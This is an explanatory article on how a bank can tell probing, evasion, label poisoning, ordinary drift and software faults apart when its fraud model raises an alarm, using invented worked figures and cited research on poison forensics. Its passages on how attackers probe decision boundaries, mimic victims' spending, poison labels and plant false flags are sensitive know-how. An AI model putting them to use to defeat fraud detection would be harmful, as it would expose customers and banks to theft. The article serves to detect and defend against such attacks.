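Once staff raise the threshold, the false-positive rate returns to normal and the problem appears to be over. Before raising it, the bank should test the higher threshold on past frauds to see how many it would miss, and check whether the false alarms came mostly from new accounts or from a few devices. Giving every exclusion an expiry date would make staff review it.

### Comparing segments and model versions

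False positives are more informative when broken down by merchant, card range, payment type or customer group. In an invented example from a Stripe guide for merchants, declines on one card brand rise for several days, although the merchant seldom sells the product in the region where people use that brand. No promotion explains the rise, so the merchant has a specific group of payments to investigate.

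A bank-wide false-positive rate could easily hide a rise in one segment. Suppose a bank handles a million legitimate payments a day, 10,000 of them in one segment. If that segment goes from 50 false positives a day to 200, its rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, but the bank-wide rate rises only from 0.50% to 0.515%. But a bank that watches 1,000 segments, each with an alarm that goes off by chance on 1% of days, will get about ten meaningless alarms a day. It should pay more attention to a rise that lasts or appears in related segments.

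Comparing model versions helps separate a change in the model from a change in the traffic. Suppose false alarms rise to 5,823 the day after a release. The bank can score the same payments with the previous model and thresholds, without acting on the results. If the old model would also have flagged about 5,800 honest payments, the traffic has probably changed, which fits probing, a sale or a software fault. If it would have flagged about 5,000, the new release caused the increase, and the bank should check for poisoned labels as well as ordinary retraining mistakes.

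Baseline shifting is an exception because it changes customers' aggregated features and so affects both versions. The comparison also requires the bank to know which payments were honest, which it often doesn't know for blocked payments.

### A random audit sample

The most direct way to find out whether blocked payments are fraudulent is to let a few through. Manapat describes how Stripe randomly released a small share of the payments its model would have blocked, then waited for disputes. In his worked example, the model scores a million payments and would block 100,000. The company releases 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is about 80%. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to be blocked, so estimated recall is 80,000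 out of 90,000, or 89%.

The invented bank could use the same method to correct its records. If it releases 1% of the 1,000 payments it blocks each day, it will have a sample of 300 after a month. If 120 prove legitimate, it can estimate that it blocks 400 legitimate payments a day and add these to the 4,590 false alarms it already knows about. The estimated share of 40% is accurate to within about five or six percentage points. The other 180 payments would be fraudulent and, at €200 each, would cost the bank €36,000. Releasing 5% would narrow the margin to about 2.5 points but cost €180,000 a month.

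The bank can reduce the cost by releasing more payments that score just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, where it has less to learn. Each released payment is then weighted by 1/p, where p is its probability of release. A payment with a 1 in 5 chance of release counts as five payments, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Manapat warns that such heavy weights make the results unstable. Stripe's rolling 90-day estimates jumped whenever a single heavily weighted payment entered or left the window. A bank should rule out this cause before it treats a jump in the estimated false-positive rate as a sign of an attack.

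Insurers face a related choice about which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that investigating only the most suspicious claims can mislead an insurer about the characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for the more suspicious ones. Manapat's rule is the reverse because a payment company loses money on each fraudulent payment it releases, whereas an insurer pays for each investigation and so wants its investigations to find fraud.

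An audit sample also makes probing a little harder, because the bank may have released an approved payment at random. But probing can distort the sample. The calculations assume that payments are independent, and Manapat points out that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. The bank should therefore release or block all the payments in a checkout session together. If one attacker uses 5,000 accounts, even the sessions are not independent. The bank would then have fewer independent cases than it thinks, and the calculated margin of error would be too small.

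## Can an attack be told from ordinary change before the labels arrive?

A random audit sample shows a bank how many honest payments it blocks, but only after disputes have had time to come in. Until then, the bank can only watch for changes in the payments and their scores, but both also change when nobody is attacking.

### Three kinds of drift

For inputs X and label Y, the three kinds of drift are changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs; P(Y), the share of fraud; and P(Y | X), the probability that a payment with given inputs is fraudulent.

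Suppose 20,000 of the invented bank's 1,000,000 daily payments go to recipients the customer has never paid, and 3% of these payments are fraudulent. The table shows a normal day and an example of each kind of drift.

| | Payments to new recipients | Frauds among them | Frauds among other payments | Share of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 20,000 | 600 (3.0%) | 1,400 (0.14%) | 0.20% |
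| Inputs change | 40,000 | 1,200 (3.0%) | 1,371 (0.14%) | 0.26% |
| Share of fraud changes | 20,561 | 1,200 (5.8%) | 2,800 (0.29%) | 0.40% |
| Relation changes | 20,000 | 200 (1.0%) | 1,800 (0.18%) | 0.20% |

In December, customers buy presents from shops they have never used, which could double the number of payments to new recipients. If criminals make twice as many attempts by the same methods, the share of fraud doubles. If they switch to shops their victims already use, the relation between a payment's features and its fraud risk changes, while the mix of payments and the share of fraud stay the same. These kinds of change overlap, because when fraud doubles, the risk of a payment to a new recipient also rises, from 3% to 5.8%, which changes the relation too.

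Successful evasion changes the relation between inputs and fraud, because fraud moves to payments that the model scores as legitimate. A new scam has the same effect even if its inventors weren't trying to evade the model. Poisoned labels can make the relation seem to change when fraud has not, because a bank counts frauds by their labels. Probing mainly changes the inputs. Before the labels arrive, the bank can fill in only the first column of the table.

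### How long the labels take

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports how long it took to block defrauded cards in a working card system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. It took a week to ten days to block a large majority.

Full reporting takes longer. Nguyen and colleagues mention cardholders who report a fraud weeks after the payment, and Han and colleagues note that chargebacks can take months. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, payment companies commonly follow payments for 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model. If 200 evasive payments got past the invented bank in one day and victims reported two-thirds of them within 30 days, the bank would know of about 133 by then.

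Researchers often assume a shorter delay. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used a 7-day delay in most of their experiments and repeated some with 15 days.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that even a week's delay in labels reduced fraud detection in tests on almost 55 million European card payments. Investigators could check 100 cards a day. A model trained on labels that arrived after a week found an average of 25 defrauded cards per 100, while an idealised model with immediate labels found 30. They conclude that payments change enough in a week to make recent examples more useful.

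They also found that precision, the share of alerts that were correct, rose and fell with the number of cards defrauded each day, even for a model they never updated. A bank's precision may therefore fall just because there is less fraud.

### The population stability index

Financial firms commonly monitor inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and compares each band's current share of traffic, cᵢ, with its share in a reference period, rᵢ:

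PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed, and by convention a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that this cutoff has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

Suppose one band normally contains 1.00% of the invented bank's payments, and 200 evasive payments raise it to 1.02%. The band contributes 0.0002 × ln(1.02), or about 0.000004, to the index, and the slight fall in the other bands adds almost nothing. To reach 0.2, which is 50,000 times larger, the band would have to grow to about 9.5% of traffic. That would take roughly 85,000 extra payments a day at a bank that normally has 2,000 frauds.

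Ordinary changes in shopping can set off the same alarm. Suppose that in December, payments under €20 fall from 50% to 30% of traffic, while payments of €20 to €100 rise from 30% to 32% and payments over €100 rise from 20% to 38%. The PSI for the amount is then 0.22.

A plain count is more sensitive to small attacks, as it is with scores just below the threshold. In a band of 10,000 payments, 200 extra payments are about twice the usual chance variation.

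### An experiment with delayed labels

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, an April 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Oleg Solozobov, tests whether monitors that need no labels can detect each kind of drift. Solozobov divided 590,540 online payments from the IEEE-CIS collection into 30-day windows. He trained a simple model on the first window and used it to score the payments in the other five. The monitors tracked the scores, 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty.

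Solozobov combined these measurements with the age and completeness of the labels into a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how far a bank can still rely on its evidence. In a separate simulation of label delays, the score fell from 0.51 after 30 days to 0.04 after 180, even without drift. The table shows the results when Solozobov altered the payment data.

| Drift | Alteration | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
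|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed | Noise, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Relation to fraud | More and more frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0 of 5 |

By the last window, relabelling had reduced the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%. The monitors' score was 0.294, the same as without relabelling, while a score calculated with the labels was 0.008.

That result follows from the design. The monitors use only the inputs and a fixed model's scores. Relabelling changes neither, so the readings had to stay the same, as they would with any dataset and any monitor of this kind. The relabelling also changed the share of fraud, so the experiment did not isolate a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

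The other two kinds of drift were detected perfectly, but the test made them easy to detect. The noise affected the whole of each window, and even the weakest noise pushed the input monitor to the bottom of its scale. Solozobov also counted a drift as detected if the score was more than 0.05 below the score for an unaltered copy of the same window. A bank has no such copy of this month's traffic, so it would have to compare this month with earlier ones. Even in the unaltered data, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows.

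Deng proves a more general limit. If the bank automatically approved a group of payments today and has no labels for them yet, its records fit both the case where all of them are honest and the case where all are fraudulent. To rule out the worse case, the bank has to assume something about how quickly fraud can change, and score movements cannot confirm that assumption.

Deng's solution is to fix a maximum daily rise in risk in advance, multiply it by the average age of the audited labels, and add the result to the audited fraud rate. Suppose audits show that 0.06% of approved payments are fraudulent, the labels are 40 days old on average, and the bank allows for a rise of 0.001 percentage points a day. Ignoring sampling error, the bank should then plan for a current rate of up to 0.10%. A maximum based on past changes may suit gradual shifts in customers' habits, but an attacker who finds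 a weakness can raise the risk much faster.

### Does evasion leave the inputs unchanged?

Solozobov describes the relabelling test as a simulation of evasion, assuming that evasion leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. That may be nearly true of careful evasion, but careless evasion changes the inputs noticeably. The fake purchases at Taobao often came from buyers with no recorded interactions, which set them apart from most genuine purchases.

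Even a careful thief adds payments whose inputs can be monitored, whereas relabelling adds none. The 200 evasive payments make up 0.02% of the invented bank's traffic, so a monitor of all payments will probably miss them. They may be noticeable in a smaller group. For example, if all 200 go to accounts less than a week old, and such accounts normally receive 1,000 payments a day, that count rises by a fifth.

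### Estimating performance without labels

A bank can estimate how much fraud it misses by adding up the scores of the payments it does not flag. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that one in twenty payments with a score of 0.05 is fraudulent. On a normal day at the invented bank, the sum would be 600. If 200 evasive payments get through with scores of 0.05, the sum rises by only 10. Estimated recall falls from 70.0% to 69.7%, while true recall falls to 63.6%.

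The estimate fails because the attack has changed the relation between scores and fraud. Research on other kinds of data often excludes this problem. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for example, estimates the accuracy of image classifiers without labels, but only for changes in the inputs.

Comparing two models avoids relying on one model's confidence. If the live model approves a group of payments that a differently designed model would flag, the bank has a reason to check them. Solozobov proposed this comparison but did not test it. The comparison fails when both models make the same mistake, for instance because both learned from the same poisoned labels. The payments that Carminati and colleagues crafted also got past several types of detector, so a second model may miss them too. The models can also disagree when honest customers start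 to behave in new ways.

### Early reports

The labels that arrive first can give an early estimate of the rest. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) uses such partial data to predict conditions in the next decision period. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Stripe uses dispute activity and provisional labels from 3DS, a system for authenticating cardholders, as early signs that a fraud model is getting worse.

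Suppose again that victims normally report two-thirds of missed frauds within 30 days. If the invented bank has 400 reports after 30 days, it can estimate that it missed 600 frauds. But if the thieves copied victims' usual spending, victims might report only half of the missed frauds in that time. The bank could then have missed 800 frauds and still have 400 reports, so its estimate would not reveal the attack.

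Immature labels can also make a good detector look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in which many of the accounts a detector flagged were not on the list of known fraudsters at the time. The platform later banned them, but anyone scoring the detector before the bans would have counted them as false positives.

Attackers may also exploit the delay. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes fraudsters who create accounts to find out which details work best and then abandon some of the accounts. The abandoned ones look fraudulent but never do anything that would justify action, so they may be labeled legitimate. The paper suggests that some fraudsters may do this deliberately to poison the data.

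Investigators' verdicts arrive sooner than most customer reports, but they mainly concern cards the model already suspected. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a model on these verdicts and tried to correct for this bias with a standard method that gives less weight to the kinds of payment investigators are most likely to check. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 73% to 68% on one dataset and from 73% to 59% on another. The correction had reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which were the most useful for finding fraud.

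### PRODEM

A bank can also train a second model to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, PRODEM, developed at Mastercard. The second model receives the same inputs as the fraud model but can be larger and slower, because it does not have to score payments while customers wait.

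Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two nine-month datasets from large card issuers, one of transactions and one of accounts. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the error model on the third, then monitored both for the remaining six. PRODEM raised an alarm in the fourth of those six months on both datasets. Four simpler methods, which checked for changes in the inputs or in the model's confidence, raised theirs in the fifth or sixth.

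On the transaction data, PRODEM found 64% of all errors, and 66% of the errors it predicted were real. The next table compares its estimates with what happened between the first and last months of the test.

| Data | Measure | Actual change | PRODEM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Transactions | False positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts | Share of fraud value caught | −32.4% | −51.3% |
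| Accounts | False positives | +173% | +144% |

PRODEM got the direction right each time, and its estimates of false positives were fairly close. Its estimates of the fraud caught were much less accurate, too high on one dataset and too low on the other. The published formula for that measure also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank does not know until the labels arrive.

The timing of the test also favoured PRODEM. Sethi and colleagues state that labels often take one to six months to arrive, but they trained their error model on data from the third month and began using it in the fourth. A bank would have to train the model on older errors.

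PRODEM's evaluation did not include an attack. PRODEM learns from the fraud model's past errors, so it may miss an evasion method that criminals adopt later. It also uses the same inputs as the fraud model, so a payment crafted to look ordinary may go undetected by both. When PRODEM raises an alarm, the bank learns that its model has probably become worse but not why.

### The first day, the first week and the fourth month

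On the first day, the bank can use its request logs, inputs, scores, alerts and model versions to establish whether the traffic has changed and in which groups of payments. That may be enough to identify crude probing, which is visible in the requests. The bank can also find labels that somebody changed without a complaint or verdict. It cannot yet tell whether more fraud is getting through, and a PSI close to zero is hardly any evidence that it isn't.

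After a week, analysts have checked many of the alerts, and some victims have complained about payments that the bank approved. The bank should compare the number of complaints with the number it had received a week after earlier payments. Suppose victims normally report 150 of a day's 600 missed frauds within a week. If the bank misses 800 and victims report at the usual rate, it will receive about 200 reports. The usual count typically varies by only about 12 by chance, so 200 reports would be good evidence that the bank was missing more fraud. The bank still could not tell whether criminals were evading the model, somebody had poisoned it, or there was simply more fraud of the usual kind.

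If nearly all the reports are in after about four months, the bank can fill in most of the missing columns in the table of drifts. If fraud has become more common among payments with the same inputs, while other kinds of payment are no riskier than before, the relation between inputs and fraud has probably changed. Small changes remain hard to classify even then. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, note that no single measure separates the kinds of drift in credit-risk models. They combined several checks and tested them on artificial shifts, but the checks responded only to the larger shifts.

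The bank also cannot tell from mature labels whether criminals targeted the model or found a gap by luck. It needs other evidence, such as related requests from before the fraud began or stolen amounts that closely match each victim's habits. It should keep those records for at least as long as the labels take to mature. By day 120, a bank that retrains every week will have released 17 new models, many of them possibly trained on frauds still labeled legitimate.

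## How to work through an ambiguous alarm

A bank that notices something odd in its payments has to act before the labels arrive four months later. It has to choose among five explanations: probing, evasion, poisoning, ordinary change and a software fault. Before testing any explanation, the investigator should copy the request logs, stored features and labels, along with the model, rules and thresholds in force, because retraining or a repair may overwrite them.

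The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Nothing definite" means that the record could look normal or abnormal if the explanation were true.

| Explanation | Requests | Inputs | Scores | Labels | Model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Related requests, often adjusted after each response | Nothing definite | Sometimes a cluster near a threshold | Nothing definite | Old and new models do equally well on archived fraud |
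| Evasion | Nothing definite | Amount and time fit the customer, but the recipient often does not | Low for payments that victims later report | Late disputes about approved payments | Both models miss the new fraud |
| Poisoning | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Often a change for one kind of payment after a release | Unexplained changes, or errors concentrated in one source | The new model does worse on some fraud that the old one caught |
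| Ordinary change | Volume follows a sale, a holiday or a new merchant | A shift among many honest customers | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Both models react in much the same way |
| Software fault | Sometimes identical retries | Stored values may differ from recomputed ones | Often a sudden jump | Sometimes missing or duplicated labels | Nothing definite |

No single column separates all five explanations, so the investigator needs several tests. Those that need no new labels are a sensible place to start.

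### Recomputing the features

A software fault is often the easiest explanation to check. The investigator takes some payments from the alarm and some from before it, recomputes their aggregated features from the raw records, and compares the results with the values the model received.

Suppose the log for the €300 payment in the earlier example shows a seven-day count of 8 and a seven-day sum of €960, while the raw records give 4 and €480. The software has probably counted every payment twice. The seven-day mean is €120 either way, so a team that monitored only averages would miss the fault.

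The recalculation should use only records the bank had at the time of the decision. Otherwise, a payment that a merchant submitted two days late would produce a mismatch even in a healthy system.

If the values match, the investigator can still check for a shifted baseline (see the third view) by excluding payments that customers have not yet had time to dispute.

If the values do not match, either faulty code or a person with access to the system could have changed them. The investigator may be able to tell which from release times and access logs. If the values match, the labels and the model have still not been checked.

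### Linking requests across accounts

The investigator should also search all accounts for requests like the ones that raised the alarm, using raw fields and the request-similarity methods described under the first view. Suppose the search finds 240 requests, spread across 60 accounts, that differ only slightly in amount. If a shop's software were resending orders after a timeout, the order numbers and amounts would usually repeat exactly. Someone searching for the classifier's decision boundary would raise the amount after an approval and lower it after a refusal.

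A shared device can link some thefts but not others. Paladini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theft. In the first, the thief steals a customer's login and connects from the thief's own device. In the second, the thief redirects payments that the customer makes on the customer's device. A search by device in the second case would find 60 unrelated customers, so the investigator would have to look for shared receiving accounts instead.

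Payments with linked requests probably have a common origin, but the links don't show what the sender wanted. If the search finds no links, a distributed campaign is still possible.

### Old fraud, new fraud and two models

Next, the bank compares the current model with the one it replaced by scoring the same archived payments with both. The payments should have complete labels, and neither model should have seen them in training. The bank should set the thresholds so that both models flag the same number of payments. Otherwise, a difference in thresholds could look like a difference between the models.

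Suppose the archive contains 2,000 frauds, of which the old model catches 1,400 and the new one 1,240. The two models disagree on 300 frauds, with the old model alone catching 230 and the new one alone catching 70. If the models were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 17. The actual difference is 160, so the new model is almost certainly worse.

Counting disagreements can also reveal much smaller losses. If the models disagreed on 100 frauds, split 70 to 30, recall would have fallen by only two percentage points, but the difference of 40 would still be four times the typical chance variation.

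Worse detection of old fraud suggests a problem with the model rather than a change in the incoming payments. It does not prove poisoning, because a mistake in retraining could have the same effect, and a model trained with more weight on recent data may stop detecting methods that criminals have abandoned. The investigator should check which frauds the new model misses. If 140 of the 160 involve one kind of transfer that criminals still use, the bank should examine the labels for those transfers first.

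A clean result also has limits. The archive contains the features as they were at the time, so it will not reveal a baseline that a thief has shifted since. It may also lack examples of the fraud that a targeted attack is meant to hide. A slow attack may have affected both models, so the bank should include a version from before the suspect period.

Once victims start to report new frauds, the bank can score those with both models too, but the comparison is easy to misread. If the bank collects 200 reported frauds that the live model approved, the live model has missed all of them by definition, and almost any other model, even a worse one, would catch a few.

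The bank therefore needs to know how many of the live model's misses the previous model usually catches. If the previous model usually catches 20 out of 200 and now catches 24, both models are missing the new frauds, and a change in the inputs is the more likely cause. If it now catches 120, the live model has probably lost some ability to detect fraud that the previous model had.

| Result on archived fraud | Old model catches about the usual number of new frauds | Old model catches far more than usual |
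|---|---|---|
| No loss | Evasion or a new scam | Narrow poisoning or a retraining mistake that the archive does not cover |
| Loss | Two changes at once, such as a weaker model and a new scam | Poisoning or a retraining mistake |

Linked requests may help to separate the two explanations in the top-left cell.

### Retraining without the suspect data

If the comparison points to the model, the bank can retrain it without the data from a suspect period or label source, as described under the third view, and see whether the loss disappears. Everything else should stay the same, including the features, settings and any random starting values.

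This test works best when all the bad labels come from one place. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies models that several organisations train together without sharing their data. It proves that leaving out one contributor can have no effect if another has supplied the same poison. The proof assumes that a model can fit the clean and the poisoned examples equally well at the same time. Any mixture of the two then leads to the same set of best models, whether poison makes up 20% of the data or 10%.

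That assumption fits a backdoor attack, in which no legitimate example contains the attacker's pattern. It fits stolen payments less well, because they resemble legitimate ones and the model has to trade off errors on one against errors on the other. Removing half of the bad labels from a fraud model might therefore restore part of its recall. Still, a bank that suspects both its online dispute form and one merchant's reports should leave each source out of the training data separately, then leave out both together.

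Leaving out every possible combination of ten sources would take 1,023 training runs. The bank could instead train a model on confirmed labels alone, then retrain it with each source added separately, which takes only ten further runs. But poison often works only in sufficient quantity, so this method might miss two sources that do harm only in combination.

Rose and colleagues also tested unlearning, an approximate form of removal that adjusts an existing model instead of training a new one. They compared it with their own method, UTrace, which measures how strongly each training example pushed the model toward a single misclassification, then averages the highest values for each contributor. In one experiment, 20 contributors supplied images, and the poison made the model misclassify a small group of similar images. The table shows the share of poisoned contributors that each method identified,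 with alarm limits meant to accuse only 0.1% of innocent contributors.

| Poisoned contributors | Unlearning | UTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 40% | 96% |
| 4 of 20 | 8% | 90% |
| 6 of 20 | 1% | 79% |
| 8 of 20 | 0% | 60% |

Against a simple backdoor, unlearning identified every poisoned contributor, while the share that UTrace identified fell from 89% to 43% as the number of poisoned contributors rose. But unlearning also wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of the innocent contributors, far more than intended. A bank does not know in advance which kind of attack it faces, so it would be unwise to clear a label source based on one method alone.

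### Tracing one fraud to its training examples

If the bank has no particular source in mind, it can start from a confirmed fraud that the model approved and search for the training examples behind the mistake. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, designed a method for doing this with neural networks:

1. For each training example, the method estimates how the model's parameters would change if the model had learned nothing from that example.
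2. It divides the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. It makes the model unlearn one cluster. To do so, it trains the model to give every class the same probability for examples in that cluster, while keeping its answers for the rest of the data.
4. It checks whether the model still makes the original mistake. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the method treats the cluster as innocent and sets it aside.
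5. It divides the remaining examples again and continues until it can set no more aside.

The test for an innocent cluster is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

where xₐ is the misclassified input, yₐ is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after unlearning. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer. In one attack on an image classifier, the average loss was 0.09 for the original model, which corresponds to a confidence of about 91%. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91, a confidence of about 0.1%, when it unlearned a poisoned one.

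Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassifications for each. At least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. The test closest to payment data used a malware classifier trained on 600,000 programs, each described by 2,351 features. On this test, the method took about 58 minutes and had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 98.2%. Of two existing defences that look for poison without starting from a misclassification, one found 15.1% of the poisoned examples and the other found none.

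The same method can help distinguish poisoning from evasion. An evasion attack or an ordinary error depends on fine details of the model, so unlearning either cluster should disrupt it. If the method can set neither cluster aside in the first round, it rules out poisoning as the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and the method correctly ruled out poisoning in every case.

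These results may not carry over to a fraud model. In the backdoor attacks on images, poison made up 10% of the training data, hundreds of times the share in the simulations by Paladini and colleagues. The fraudulent payments in those simulations also looked like the victims' legitimate ones, so unlearning the legitimate payments might change the misclassification too, and the method could miss the poisoning.

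Many fraud detectors are also tree-based models, which lack the gradients the method uses to cluster examples. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) offers a partial substitute, which estimates how a prediction would change without a given training example, assuming the tree structure stays the same. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) compares many such methods, because they may behave differently in trees than in neural networks. Methods that measure one example at a time can still perform poorly on poison that works only as a group. When Shan and colleagues tried one on a poisoned neural network, its precision and recall were both below 69%.

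Newer methods mostly trace poison to contributors rather than individual examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that many participants train together without sharing their data. This may become useful to banks that jointly build a fraud model.

Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker crafts a mistake that the method wrongly traces to an innocent supplier of data. They recommend having a person confirm the result and keeping reliable records of where the data came from. A trace is a good reason to check a customer's or merchant's labels, but a bank should not accuse anyone on that evidence alone.

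### A worked case

Suppose the invented bank finds near-identical requests from many accounts, all with scores just below the approval threshold of 0.3. Before looking at the requests, the bank estimated the probability of each explanation from the outcomes of earlier alarms. These estimates are the priors. The likelihood is the probability of seeing this pattern if a given explanation is true. Ordinary change includes software faults. All the figures are invented.

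| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 17% |
| Probing | 5% | 0.6 | 0.030 | 58% |
| Evasion | 4% | 0.3 | 0.012 | 23% |
| Poisoning | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.052 | 100% |

Each updated probability is the product in its row divided by the total of 0.052. Probing was unlikely at first but is now the most likely explanation, because the pattern is 60 times as likely under probing as under ordinary change.

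The result depends heavily on how often honest traffic produces the pattern. If the likelihood under ordinary change were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the probability of ordinary change would rise to 51% and that of probing would fall to 34%. The bank can measure this likelihood by running the same search on several months of past traffic. The likelihoods under the attack explanations are harder to estimate because the bank has far fewer examples of attacks.

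The bank next compares the old and new models on archived fraud and finds no difference. Suppose the probability of this result is 95% if nobody has poisoned the model and 30% if somebody has. The probability of poisoning then falls from 2% to about 0.6%, and the other three probabilities hardly change. The comparison is quick, but it doesn't help the bank choose between probing and evasion.

A loss on old fraud would have changed the estimates more. If such a loss has a 70% probability under poisoning and 5% otherwise, the probability of poisoning would rise from 2% to 22%. Probing would still be the most likely explanation at 46%, so the bank would need to examine the labels before blaming poisoning for the alarm.

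To separate probing from evasion, the investigator checks whether the amounts rise after approvals and fall after refusals. Suppose that, among alarms with near-identical requests, this pattern appears in 70% of probing cases, 10% of evasion and poisoning cases, and 5% of ordinary ones. If the investigator finds the pattern, the probability of probing rises from 58% to 92%.

Those percentages must apply to alarms that already show near-identical requests. Otherwise, the bank may count the same evidence twice. For example, a device counter and a similarity detector might both react to the same 240 requests. If an analyst treated the two signals as independent and applied the table's likelihoods twice, the probability of probing would rise from 58% to 83% without any new information.

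### More than one cause

The calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but one campaign can combine all three attacks, as the fourth view emphasises.

The bank can allow for this by adding a third explanation, that probing and evasion are both happening. Suppose it divides the 9% prior for probing and evasion into 3% for probing alone, 2% for evasion alone and 4% for both. Suppose it also gives the combination the same likelihood as probing, 0.6. After the near-identical requests, the combination has a probability of 41%, probing alone 31% and evasion alone 10%.

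The probability that somebody is evading the model is therefore about 52%, up from 23% in the first calculation. A bank that had concluded that probing was the only explanation might have limited the requests and let the stolen payments go through.

For the same reason, the investigator should record separately whether somebody is studying the model, whether fraud is getting through, and whether bad labels have reached the training data. The last of these can change during the investigation if the bank retrains before victims have disputed the stolen payments.

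### First responses that the bank can undo

A diagnosis at 58% is too uncertain to justify permanent measures, but the bank can still take steps that would do little harm if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

| Leading explanation | First response | How to undo it | What to put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Limit the linked requests and ask those customers for extra authentication | Lift the limit | Closing accounts |
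| Evasion | Hold similar payments for review before the money leaves | Release the payments | Retraining on labels that nobody has checked |
| Poisoning | Pause retraining, set the suspect labels aside and prepare an older model | Restore the labels and resume | Deleting data or accusing whoever supplied it |
| Ordinary change | Keep the model and check a random sample of payments | Stop the extra checks | Raising thresholds to silence the alarm |
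| Software fault | Return to the last working version of the software | Release the corrected version | Training on the faulty features |

Holding a payment is usually worth the inconvenience, because financial institutions recover less than 25% of their fraud losses by their own estimate, according to Paladini and colleagues. The hold should have a time limit so that an honest customer is not left waiting while the investigation continues.

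Going back to an older model may take longer than expected. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, strict quality checks and manual validation delay new releases at financial institutions. A bank that wants to roll back within hours should therefore keep an earlier version approved, compatible with the current features and ready to run. Before switching, it should test that version on recent fraud.

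Pausing retraining has a drawback too, since even a week's delay in labels reduced fraud detection in tests by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. If the bank suspects only a few labels, it can leave those out and retrain on the rest.

In the worked case, the bank could limit the linked requests, hold any linked payments to new recipients, and keep all the linked payments out of the training data until customers confirm them. Together, these steps cover probing, evasion and the combined campaign. If the requests turn out to come from a shop's faulty software, some honest customers will have had to authenticate twice or wait for a payment.

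When the labels are complete, the bank should record which explanations proved correct and which patterns it saw at the time. After 50 resolved alarms, it will have a usable estimate of how often ordinary change is the cause. But if only 1% of alarms involve poisoning, it probably won't have seen any, and its figures for poisoning will still be guesses.
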